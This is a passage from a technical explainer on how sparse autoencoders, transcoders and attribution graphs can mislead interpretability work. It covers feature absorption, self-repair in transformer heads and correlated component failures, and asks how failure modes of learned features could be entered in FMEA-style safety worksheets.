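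Nobody has a list of true features for a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. The first kept the decoder directions at their random starting values. The second let them change, but only while keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. The third kept the encoder directions random. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. "Probing" is how well the single best latent classifies a property such as sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. "Editing" tests whether changing latents can make the model answer that Paris is in Japan while it still answers that Parisians speak French.

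| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On interpretability (how well a label predicts when its latent is active), the handicapped SAEs reached 0.87 and the trained ones 0.90.

So a good score on these tests does not show that training has found the model's features, because with 73,728 latents, one will track almost any property reasonably well by chance. For the same reason, the label score of 96 out of 100 for GPT-2 small's "cryptographic keys" latent is weak evidence.

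The results do not show that a trained SAE's latents are random. The close matches in probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72) come from different handicapped SAEs, and the one with the frozen decoder edits much worse than the trained SAE. Across all models and layers, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on probing in 21 of them and on editing in 20.

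The handicapped SAEs also learn a good deal. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn when each latent should be active. When the decoder must stay within a cosine of 0.8 of its random start, it can still move a long way toward a feature. If r is the random start and f is a feature's direction at right angles to it, then 0.8r + 0.6f is allowed, and its cosine with f is 0.6. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train the three handicapped versions beside it and report the gap on each score.

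### Oddities that come from the training objective

An SAE can also behave strangely because doing so lowers its loss. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the latents must meet when no small change to them would lower the loss. It assumes an ideal SAE, whose encoder always finds the best values.

For two latents, the main condition depends on c, the cosine between their decoder directions, and m, the second latent's average value over all inputs. Among inputs where the first latent is inactive, the second latent's smallest value must be at most (1 − c)m and its largest must be at least (1 − c)m. The same must hold with the latents' roles swapped. Roughly, each latent must still vary when the other is inactive.

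Suppose 10% of texts mention dogs, 2% mention labradors, and each latent has the value 1 when active. The labrador latent's average is then 0.02. If the dog latent is active on every text that mentions dogs, the labrador latent is 0 whenever the dog latent is inactive. The condition then requires (1 − c) × 0.02 to be 0, which is true only if the two directions are identical. A general latent and a specific one therefore cannot both be correct in an optimal SAE.

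Now suppose the dog latent is inactive on labradors. When it is inactive, the labrador latent is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1, and (1 − c) × 0.02 always lies between 0 and 0.04, so the condition holds for any pair of directions. It also holds with the two latents swapped. This arrangement is called feature absorption, and it would appear even if the model represented "dog" perfectly on every labrador.

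Dorrell explains several other oddities in the same way:

- A wider SAE splits a latent such as "maths" into "geometry", "topology" and so on. One latent pointing straight at an activation costs less than two that add up to it, so with enough latents the best solution can have a separate one for every input. Continued splitting is therefore no evidence of ever finer concepts in the model.
- Some latents come in pairs with opposite directions. A latent cannot be negative, so the SAE needs two of them for a quantity that varies in both directions, and neither is active on more than about half of the inputs.
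- Even a perfectly trained SAE of unlimited width can leave a residual as long as λ, the constant in the sparsity penalty, on any input.

He then checked the main condition on a public SAE for GPT-2 small that was trained on web text. Among the 3,700 latents that were active often enough to test, no pair broke it on web text or English Wikipedia. Some pairs broke it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, one latent marks French loan words in English text. On French Wikipedia it is active very widely, including whenever a grammatical latent for "as" or "like" is active, so the two are related there as dog and labrador are.

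If the condition fails on distant data, further training on that data would change the latents. Their labels come from text on which the condition held, so an analyst should not rely on them here. The check requires no labels and can reveal a problem before anyone finds a wrong activation. But it measures only how well the SAE fits the data, and GPT-2's own processing of the French may be unchanged. Passing the check is also only weak evidence that a latent is sound, because absorbed latents pass it too.

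### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it describes a step of the computation. Researchers use transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show how latents influence one another on a particular prompt. Lindsey and colleagues used such a graph to trace the Karpathy error.

Such a graph describes a replacement for the model. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that when transcoders supply all the MLP outputs, the model's top prediction stays the same on only about 50% of prompts. To study a single prompt, researchers add corrections that make the replacement match the model exactly on that prompt, whether or not the latents are right.

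Agreement can be much higher. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) looked for circuits in models of four sizes and did not find one of the circuits in the smallest model. The transcoders might have been at fault, but the replacement for that model chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time, which the paper takes to rule them out. This agreement makes the transcoders an unlikely cause but doesn't rule them out, because a replacement can produce the right token in a different way, and the remaining 1.3% could include the prompt under investigation.

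In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) asked which transcoder latents correspond to anything in the model. They found that many are copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. In late layers, these copies often account for about half of all activations or more. They also compared each transcoder's Jacobian, which describes how each output changes with a tiny change in each input, with that of the MLP it imitates. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and the neuron copies alone, but 0.05 for all the other latents together.

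The neuron copies were also more repeatable than the other latents. Of about a million latents in one transcoder, only 22,000 had a close match in a second transcoder trained from a different random start, and nearly half of those were neuron copies. In the type of transcoder used for this test, many of the other latents had barely moved from their random starting directions.

This is good evidence against treating every latent as part of the model's mechanism, but the others can still be useful. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent was most active on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while single neurons almost never were. The Jacobian also measures only the effect of tiny changes. In a second type of transcoder, a substantial number of latents recurred without copying a neuron.

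Graphs between TopK SAEs have a further problem, because a small change in the model can replace one active latent with another. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, set one latent at a time to zero and recorded which latents the SAE at the next layer selected. On five public pairs of SAEs, the selection changed in 74 to 89% of cases, but a standard graph is calculated as if it stayed the same. On one pair, the standard graph's median error in predicting the latents' new values was 0.739, where 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as predicting no change. Selecting the latents again from the predicted scores cut the error to 0.121.

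The new selection predicted the latents better than the standard graph did, but it predicted the model's output less well. Li tested both on the change in the model's preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The average error was 0.146 with the standard graph and 0.285 with the new selection, which was worse than the 0.237 from assuming that nothing changed. The latents that entered or left the selection added up to a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the change in the model's own activation, and a change in the residual cancelled the excess. Much of what seems to happen when latents switch on and off is therefore only a small change in the model that the SAE represents with different latents. After an intervention, an analyst should check the model's output before the next layer's latents.

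### Latents picked from thousands

An analyst who compares thousands of latents with a list of wrong answers will find some that match by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) limits these false discoveries with knockoffs, a statistical method. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent. It has the same correlations with the other latents, but it carries no information about the property of interest beyond what the real latents carry.

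He trained one classifier on the real latents and their knockoffs together. A latent's score W is the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight. A latent with no information of its own is equally likely to beat its knockoff or lose to it, so the number of large negative scores shows roughly how many of the large positive ones are luck. The method keeps the latents with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest value for which

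(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

For film-review sentiment, it kept 129 of the 512 most active latents in an SAE for Pythia-70M. At most 11 latents could have had an equally large negative score.

The 0.1 limit applies to the expected share of false discoveries among the latents kept. This guarantee depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the latents, and Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, although latents are often zero. The test can miss weak signals, and two latents with the same information can each make the other look unnecessary, so the results don't support his conclusion that the other 75% of latents carry no relevant signal. A latent that passes is informative about sentiment, but that isn't evidence that the model uses it.

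### The case for using SAEs anyway

SAEs do learn something about the model. Shi and colleagues report tests on a small transformer trained on chess games, where researchers know the true state of the board. Coverage measures how well the best single latent identifies each property of the board. The best SAEs scored 0.48, compared with 0.11 for SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights. When the researchers rebuilt the board from groups of very precise latents, the best SAEs scored 0.85 and the random-weight ones 0.01. SAEs with a frozen decoder also did markedly worse than those with a trained decoder at controlling how GPT-2 small chooses between two names.

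Linear probes scored 0.98 on both chess measures, so they are the better tool when the analyst already knows which property to look for. But a probe requires someone to name the property and collect examples. With an SAE, the analyst can find a candidate property that nobody had thought of, then test it on the model itself. The SAE's errors matter much less in this role, because a wrong candidate wastes some time but doesn't become a finding. A latent that doesn't match any feature can also be a good warning signal if someone has measured how often it is wrong.

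### Five tests for one incident

In an invented example, a customer writes to a supermarket's recipe assistant, "We're a nut-free household. What can I do with rice noodles?" The assistant suggests noodles in peanut sauce. An analyst finds that an SAE latent labeled "food allergies" did not activate on the message and suspects that the model did not represent the restriction.

The error recurs on every machine, so it is systematic. The analyst writes down the requirement that the assistant must not suggest nuts to a customer whose household avoids them. She then writes 50 similar messages with "nut-free" and 50 with "allergic to nuts". The assistant suggests nuts in response to 38 of the first set and 3 of the second.

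The analyst first probes the raw activations, because this bypasses the SAE. She trains a linear probe to detect that a household avoids nuts, on messages that use many wordings but never "nut-free". The probe's average reading is 4.0 on the "allergic" messages, 3.8 on the "nut-free" ones, and 0.1 on messages that mention nuts without any restriction. Its reading on the original message is 3.9. She repeats the procedure on a copy of the model with random weights, because a probe can sometimes succeed from the words alone. In the chess study, for example, probes on an untrained model scored 0.89 for the right to castle. Here the probe on the untrained copy gives no useful reading, so the trained model has represented the restriction at nearly full strength.

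**Ablate, and watch the answer.** When she lowers the probe's reading to 0.1 on the "allergic" messages, suggestions of nuts rise from 3 to 35, so later layers do use this direction. The other interventions are on the "nut-free" messages:

| Intervention | Suggestions of nuts, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 38 |
| Raise the probe's reading to 4.0 | 37 |
| Switch on the "food allergies" latent at its usual value | 36 |
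| Remove part of the "free of an ingredient" latent | 9 |
| Remove an equally strong random latent | 37 |

The fourth row comes from comparing the latents on the two sets of messages. One latent, labeled "free of an ingredient", is active on "nut-free" but not on "allergic". Its direction partly overlaps with the probe's, so the analyst removes only the part that doesn't overlap. This corrects 29 answers and makes none of the 12 correct ones wrong.

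The analyst trains seven more SAEs: five of the same size from different random starts, one that is twice as wide, and one that allows twice as many active latents. Allowing too many active latents is safer than allowing too few, because in the toy experiments of *Sparse but Wrong*, latents trained with too low a limit did not fully recover when the limit was raised later in training. The allergy latent fails to activate on most "nut-free" messages in four of the five repeats and in the wider SAE, but it activates on 44 of the 50 in the SAE that allows more active latents. All seven SAEs have a counterpart of the "free of an ingredient" latent, and removing the same part of it leaves between 8 and 14 bad suggestions. The harmful effect therefore doesn't depend on which SAE is used, although the allergy latent's failure to activate does.

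**Inspect the residual.** If p is the probe's direction, its reading splits exactly into

p·x = Σ zᵢ(p·dᵢ) + p·c + p·e

where zᵢ and dᵢ are the value and direction of latent i, and c is the decoder's offset. On the original message, the "free of an ingredient" latent supplies 3.0 of the 3.9, the other latents and the offset 0.5, and the residual 0.4. Most of the information about the restriction has gone to the more specific latent, as in absorption. Swapping in the residuals from "allergic" messages still leaves 37 suggestions of nuts, so the cause isn't hidden there.

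**Rewriting the label** comes last because the analyst must first know what the latent responds to. The analyst reads passages from the latent's whole range of activation, including zero, and from several kinds of text. A pattern in the top examples alone proves little. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a real coordinate of the language model BERT, and in 82% of the sets for random directions. The "food allergies" latent responds to "allergic", "allergy" and "hives" but not to "nut-free" or "suitable for coeliacs", so "words for allergic reactions" describes it better.

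The model failed through wrong downstream use. It represented the restriction, and later layers could use it, but another signal outweighed it. The latent's failure to activate came from the SAE and did not affect the answer. The latent's label was also too broad. The supermarket should retrain the model on messages like this one, because a better SAE would not keep peanuts out of the recipe. If the supermarket also used the latent to warn staff about customers with allergies, the missed activation would also be a failure of the warning system.

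### When the tests cannot decide

If the probe had found nothing, the analyst could not have concluded that the model had missed the restriction, because a linear probe can miss information that a nonlinear one recovers. For the two features that share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear probe explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A readout that sets negative values to zero explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, where p is how often each feature occurs, or 99% when p = 0.01. The analyst could try a nonlinear probe, but a powerful enough one can learn to compute the restriction from the words in the message, even if the model never computed it.

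A probe may also succeed even when changing the model's activations to alter the probe's reading has no effect on the answer. The model may not use the information, or it may have a second copy elsewhere, as probably happened with the known–unknown direction in Llama 3.1 8B. Changing activations in several places at once can sometimes reveal the copy, but the more the analyst changes, the less we can learn from the result about how the model normally works.

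Sometimes the retrained SAEs have no latents in common. Shi and colleagues describe evidence that unstable latents can still lie within a group of directions that recurs from run to run. The analyst may then be able to show that the group affects the answer, but has no good reason to attribute the effect to any single latent in it. If the effect comes from the residual, she can establish that the model failed and at which layer, but can't describe what went wrong.

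The tests also need a requirement and a recurring failure. If the latent had been meant to mark medical allergies, it would have been correct for it not to activate on "nut-free", since a household can avoid nuts for other reasons. If the assistant had suggested peanuts once and never again on 50 similar messages, the analyst could still examine the original message, but she couldn't tell whether what she found there had caused the suggestion or only coincided with it.

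## Do features fail independently of one another?

An FMEA examines failures one at a time. NASA's *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment* (2024) describes the goal as finding out how any single failure can affect the system. This keeps the work manageable, because a system of 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs. It also exposes single point failures, where the failure of one part alone stops the whole system. But the UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA* guidance warns that analysts may overlook important combinations of failures. To find the probability of an accident, analysts need another method, such as a fault tree, which works backwards from the accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

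Suppose the company that sorts customer messages installs a second detector for French, so that a French message gets through unnoticed only if both detectors miss it. Each misses 5% of French messages. The chance that both miss is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of French messages. If they fail independently, the second misses 5% of the messages the first misses, so 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of French messages get past both. If both miss exactly the messages in capitals, the second misses everything the first misses, so 5% get past both and the second detector adds nothing.

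The probability that both detectors miss a French message is the share of French messages that lie in both detectors' failing regions. The failures are independent only if the second detector misses exactly 5% of the messages that the first one misses, and there is usually no reason to expect that.

The product of two detectors' miss rates can be badly wrong as an estimate of how often both miss, even if the regions where they fail don't coincide. Suppose a tenth of French messages are hard because they are short and misspelled, and each detector misses 41% of these and 1% of the rest, or 5% overall. Even if the misses are independent within each group, both detectors miss the same 0.1 × 0.41² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 1.69% of messages, nearly seven times the product of their overall miss rates, 0.25%.

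Hardware components can also fail together. NASA distinguishes common-cause failures, which share an origin such as vibration, heat or bad calibration, from common-mode failures, which come from a design defect that every copy has. The springs in a gas line's two shutdown valves are unlikely to both snap in the same month, but if the designer chose too weak a spring for that model, both valves will stick when the pressure is high.

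Engineers check for such shared causes in a separate analysis, and may move the parts apart or buy them from different makers. They also include shared causes in the calculation. In the beta-factor model, a share β of each part's failures affects both parts, so the probability that both fail is about βp + ((1 − β)p)². With p = 5% and β = 10%, this is 0.7%, compared with 0.25% if the failures were independent. The company can measure the overlap directly by running both detectors on the same 2,000 French messages. Each should miss about 100, and if their failures are independent, only about 5 messages should be missed by both.

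### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed using redundancy to protect software from design faults. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. The abstract of *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* traces the idea to redundant hardware, where parts wear out independently enough for backups to help a great deal, but adds that the same conclusion doesn't automatically follow for software.

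Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In their experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

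The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If program i fails with probability pᵢ and the programs are independent, then

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P₁ = P₀ × the sum of pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) over all programs

P(more than one fails) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, more than one should have failed on about 126 of the million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, about a hundred standard deviations higher. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. One program failed on only 71 inputs, and two programs from the other university also failed on all 71.

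Some students had made the same mistake. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of the two. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, as with the short, misspelled messages.

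The experiment covered one task, and the longest program had about a thousand lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that a voting system may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify this assumption at the reliability critical systems need. By the 3/p rule, showing with 95% confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs would take about three billion runs without a joint failure. The question has become practical again because language models can now write many versions of a program cheaply, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes.

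### What features share

Two features in a language model may not fail independently, because they come from the same training run and are computed from the same text by the same earlier layers. When a customer writes "BONJOUR" instead of "bonjour", the model receives different tokens, which can weaken its features for French, for greetings and for anything else that depends on recognising the word. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) worksheet would list these failures in separate rows, although they all have one cause.

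Superposition can make two features' failures completely dependent. The tiny network that stores two rare features in one number misses either both or neither. It misses each on one input in ten thousand, so it also misses both at that rate. Multiplying the two rates would wrongly give one input in a hundred million.

A second SAE is only a partial remedy, because it takes the same activations as input. If the model represents French text in capitals weakly, both SAEs may miss it. Similarly, larger SAEs tend to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

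The latents within one SAE also affect each other. In a TopK SAE, a latent that is wrongly active can displace one that should have been active, so the two errors occur together. Dependence can also help when feature absorption occurs, because a more specific latent is active where the general one is not. A monitor that uses both would therefore miss a smaller share of words than the product of their separate miss rates.

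### Backup heads and self-repair

Components can also depend on each other because later ones respond when an earlier one is missing, which researchers call self-repair. Wang and colleagues observed this in GPT-2 small in 2022, when ablating all the Name Mover Heads hardly reduced the model's preference for the right name.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested whether later layers compensate when an earlier one is disrupted, using a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They replaced one layer's attention output with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer added to the score of the model's original answer. In their examples, a later attention layer added more than before, and late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. For replacements in the middle layers,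 the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. Training didn't use dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation for this compensation, although Wang and colleagues had guessed that it was.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then ablated single heads in several families of models, on ordinary text instead of one task. They define

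self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the score rose after the ablation.

Part of the repair involves no backup at all. Before computing the final scores, a model divides its activations by a number S that is proportional to their length. Ablating a head often shortens the activations, so S falls to S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

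change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

Suppose the original score is 15 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing a head that contributes 0.5 then changes the score by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, instead of −0.5. The difference of 0.29 is self-repair, all of it due to rescaling. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of the self-repair they measured.

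Other apparent repairs come from components that were lowering the answer's score. In the names task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of self-repair to the two Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower a name's score less when the Name Movers stop raising it. Ahmad and colleagues later found consistent results for most of the heads they could test.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect again in GPT-2 small. Removing the three Name Movers lowered the score difference between the names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the contribution of the eight documented backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the Name Movers but held the backup heads at their original outputs, the score difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response preserves part of the model's performance. Rescaling explains little of this response, because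 the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance when the researchers held the scaling fixed.

The backup heads already contribute 0.57, so they are not switched off, although Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant. Their contribution grew as the researchers removed more Name Movers, but a counteracting component could produce the same growth. The evidence that these heads depend on the Name Movers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are spares that stay inactive until the Name Movers fail.

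### What a single ablation misses

In an invented example, a main head adds 2 to the right answer's score, a backup head adds 1.7 only when the main head is missing, and the rest of the model adds 1.

| Removed | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 0 |
| Main head | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Backup head | 3.0 | 0 |
| Both heads | 1.0 | 2.0 |

An analyst who ablates one head at a time would conclude that neither matters much. The two separate losses add up to 0.3, but removing both heads together produces a loss of 2.0. The difference of 1.7 is their interaction. The 0.3 is correct for the loss if only the main head stops, but it greatly understates how much that head normally contributes. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that removing the Name Movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

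They propose measuring each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main group, and ranking heads by the increase. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the result depends on which heads are removed. The method did less well across twelve tests on four kinds of mechanism, where its ranking had an average correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair each head did.

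Ablation also differs from a natural failure because it removes a head's output. In the sentence where Courtney gives someone a bone, the Name Movers still produced output but copied the wrong name. The backup heads read the same residual stream and may follow the same misleading signal. Their response to ablation is therefore weak evidence that they would correct a wrong name.

There is some evidence that layers correct one another in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one has just added, mostly in the first two thirds of the model. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions. Two layers could show this pattern merely because they process the same text, so the researchers multiplied one layer's contribution by factors from 0 to 2 and changed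 nothing else. The next layer opposed that contribution more strongly as the factor rose, which is good evidence that it depends directly on the previous layer's output.

They suggest that a layer activates several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit. For example, a layer might activate "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the final "202" in "1,808,202", and the next might keep only "million". They did not test this explanation. If it is right, some latents are active on content that the next layer removes. An engineer would record a spurious activation at one layer, but its effect on the answer would depend on whether the next layer removed it.

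### How many neurons can crash?

Since models can often lose a component and still give the right answer, it is natural to ask how many losses they are guaranteed to survive. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, proved a bound for small networks. Take a network with one hidden layer, in which every neuron's output lies between 0 and 1 and a crashed neuron outputs 0. Let ε be the largest error that users can accept, ε′ the largest error of the intact network on any input, and w the largest weight, ignoring its sign, from any neuron to the output. The network stays within the acceptable error if the number of crashed neurons, N, satisfies

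N ≤ (ε − ε′) / w

Each neuron crash can change the output by at most w, so N crashes add at most Nw to the existing error ε′. If the allowed error ε is 0.1, ε′ = 0.04 and w = 0.01, the network can lose any six neurons. This is a worst-case figure, and the network will often survive more crashes.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui assume that neurons fail independently, but the bound holds for any six crashed neurons, whatever the cause. Independence affects the chance that more than six crash. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons and each has a 0.1% chance of crashing during a mission. If they crash independently, the chance of losing more than six is about one in 12,000. Suppose instead that the neurons sit on 100 chips, ten to a chip, and each chip has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, which crashes all ten of its neurons. Each neuron is as reliable as before, but the chance of losing more than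 six is now 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

Neurons that output arbitrary wrong values do more damage than neurons that crash. A single neuron that can output any number can shift the network's answer by any amount, so no network can tolerate even one unless something limits the size of its signal. In a deeper network, the bound on the output error also multiplies the error at every later layer by the number of working neurons, the largest weight and the steepness of the activation function. For a large language model, such a bound would probably be too loose to be useful.

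The theorems suit damaged hardware because they compare a neuron's output with what the intact network would have computed. A feature that misses French in capitals is doing what the intact network does, so by this definition nothing has failed. Its mistakes are already part of ε′. Because ε′ is the largest error on any input, one input that the intact network gets badly wrong can use up the whole error allowance, leaving none for crashes. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes the same point about redundancy in general. Redundancy can turn unreliable parts into a reliable system, but the standard calculations ignore design faults. Spreading the feature for French over ten times as many neurons could protect it from crashes, but it would still miss French in capitals.

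## Can these failures be entered in an FMEA worksheet?

An engineer can list many of the ways a valve fails by looking at its parts, because springs snap and seals leak. Software has no such parts, so engineers who apply FMEA to it usually begin at the output and list the ways it could differ from what the rest of the system needs. Many aerospace and automotive companies start with three: the software does not provide a function when it should, provides it when it should not, or provides it incorrectly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Research Information Letter 1002* mentions this practice but calls three modes too few for a reactor's safety system.

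For a feature, the "Failure mode" column looks easy to fill in. A missing activation is a function not provided, and a spurious activation is a function provided when not needed. The effect and occurrence columns are much harder to fill in.

### Guide words for software

Finer lists come from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method that the chemical industry has used since the 1970s. A team combines each flow in a plant with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For "no" and "coolant flow", the team asks what could stop the coolant and what would happen next. As *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) points out, the guide words name possible deviations from normal operation, not failure modes of components. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) applies the same procedure to systems with learned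 components.

Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, adapted HAZOP to software and named the result SHARD, for Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design. Its analysts examine the information that passes between components. Each message should arrive with a particular value at a particular time, which gives five guide words:

- Omission: the message never arrives.
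- Commission: a message arrives when there should be none.
- Early: the message arrives too soon, by the clock or relative to other events.
- Late: the message arrives too late, in either sense.
- Value: the message contains the wrong information.

Pumfrey began with six, because he divided wrong values into those that the receiver could detect and those it could not. In a later trial he realised that omissions and late messages can also be detectable or undetectable, so he gave detection its own column.

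### Eleven lists of failure modes

In 2008 the NRC's commissioners asked their staff for a progress report on the failure modes of digital safety systems, after an advisory committee complained that nobody understood them well. The staff interviewed experts, reviewed more than 150 documents and compared eleven sets of failure modes. Their reference set has four failure modes: a module performs its function at the wrong time, produces the wrong value, does something unwanted, or interferes with another module. The staff could match 41 of the 57 entries in the other ten sets to at least one of these four.

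They then combined the sets into a list of nine: no output on demand, output without demand, incorrect value, incorrect timing, incorrect duration, intermittent output, fluttering output, interference with another system, and "Byzantine" behaviour, in which one element of a distributed system behaves arbitrarily and disrupts the others.

The staff thought the list could help engineers design a system or diagnose one that was performing badly. They did not think it could show that a system was safe enough, because any particular system might fail in a way that was not on the list. Michael Holloway of NASA told them that with a moderately complex system, "you can never be sure that you've got a comprehensive set". The staff also found six versions of FMEA for software, all adapted from hardware methods, and no sound technical reason to require any of them.

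They reached these conclusions about software that people had designed, usually with a written specification. A list of failure modes for a language model's features is even less likely to be complete.

### Fitting the words to features

The guide words match some failures of features much better than others.

| Event | Generic mode | SHARD guide word | Nearest mode on the NRC's list | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
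| Spurious activation | Provided when not required | Commission | Output without demand | Good |
| Missing activation | Not provided when required | Omission | No output on demand | Good |
| Wrong strength | Provided incorrectly | Value | Incorrect value | Good only if someone knows the right strength |
| Wrong downstream use | None for this feature | None for this feature | Interference | Poor |

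Even the good matches depend on a threshold. Software can send no message at all, but a network computes a value for every latent at every token, and an inactive latent has the value zero. So strictly speaking, every wrong activation is a wrong value. An activation of 0.8 is an omission if the analyst treats only values above 1 as active, and a weak value if the analyst treats anything above zero as active. Pumfrey found similar overlaps in software, where a record with a missing entry could count as an omission or as a wrong value. He advised analysts to choose one and use it consistently.

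Wrong strength is harder to use because a tester can usually tell whether a sentence is in French, but not how active the feature for French should be. The tester could compare the activation with its usual range on similar sentences, or find the strength at which later layers start to give the right answer. Neither is a specification of the correct strength, and the two methods may give different results.

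Wrong downstream use fits the worksheet worst because the feature's own activation is correct, so no guide word applies to it. If one later component uses the activation wrongly, the analyst can record a wrong value in that component's output. If many small contributions outweigh the activation, there may be no single component to list as the cause. The closest entry on the NRC's list is "interference", which covers a module whose correct and timely output disturbs another module. It fairly describes the recognised name that suppressed a refusal in the question about Karpathy's papers, but it doesn't cover an activation that later layers don't use.

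Some of the remaining words could apply to a network. "Duration" could describe a feature that marks text inside quotation marks and stays active after they close. "Intermittent" is mostly misleading, because a feature that seems to turn on and off unpredictably usually depends on an unidentified property of the input.

"Late" can mean that a model completes an intermediate step in too late a layer. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to identify John Lennon before it can get to Yoko Ono. They collected prompts that models completed wrongly despite getting each fact right separately. They argue that the model sometimes identifies Lennon so late that the remaining layers no longer hold the fact about his spouse. To test this, they copied an activation from a later layer back into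 an earlier one, which in effect gives the model more layers to work with. For up to 66% of the wrong answers, some choice of the two layers produced the right answer.

This shows that "late" can refer to position in the sequence of layers rather than time. But the 66% includes every error that at least one pair of layers repaired, so some of the repairs may be luck. And the intermediate answer appeared later on average in the wrong cases in only four of the six models. Lateness probably explains some of these errors, but it is not clear how many.

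### Four requirements for a row

A row in the worksheet asserts that a part can go wrong in a certain way, with a certain effect and at a certain rate. For a learned part, four things are necessary to support that assertion:

1. a stated function;
2. an observable deviation from it;
3. an effect that someone has shown by intervening on the part;
4. a rate for a named input distribution.

The analyst has to state the function first, because nobody can identify an omission without knowing what should have arrived. SHARD analysts write down what each flow is supposed to do before they apply any guide word, and they check that the intended behaviour is itself safe. They can take most of this from the design, but someone analysing a learned feature has no design to work from and still has to write the function before looking at the errors.

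The second requirement is necessary because guide words only suggest possible deviations. Pumfrey distinguishes these from the deviations the system can actually produce, and engineers in one of his trials had difficulty because they confused the two. To show that a feature actually deviates, a tester needs inputs for which someone knows, without consulting the feature, whether the condition is present.

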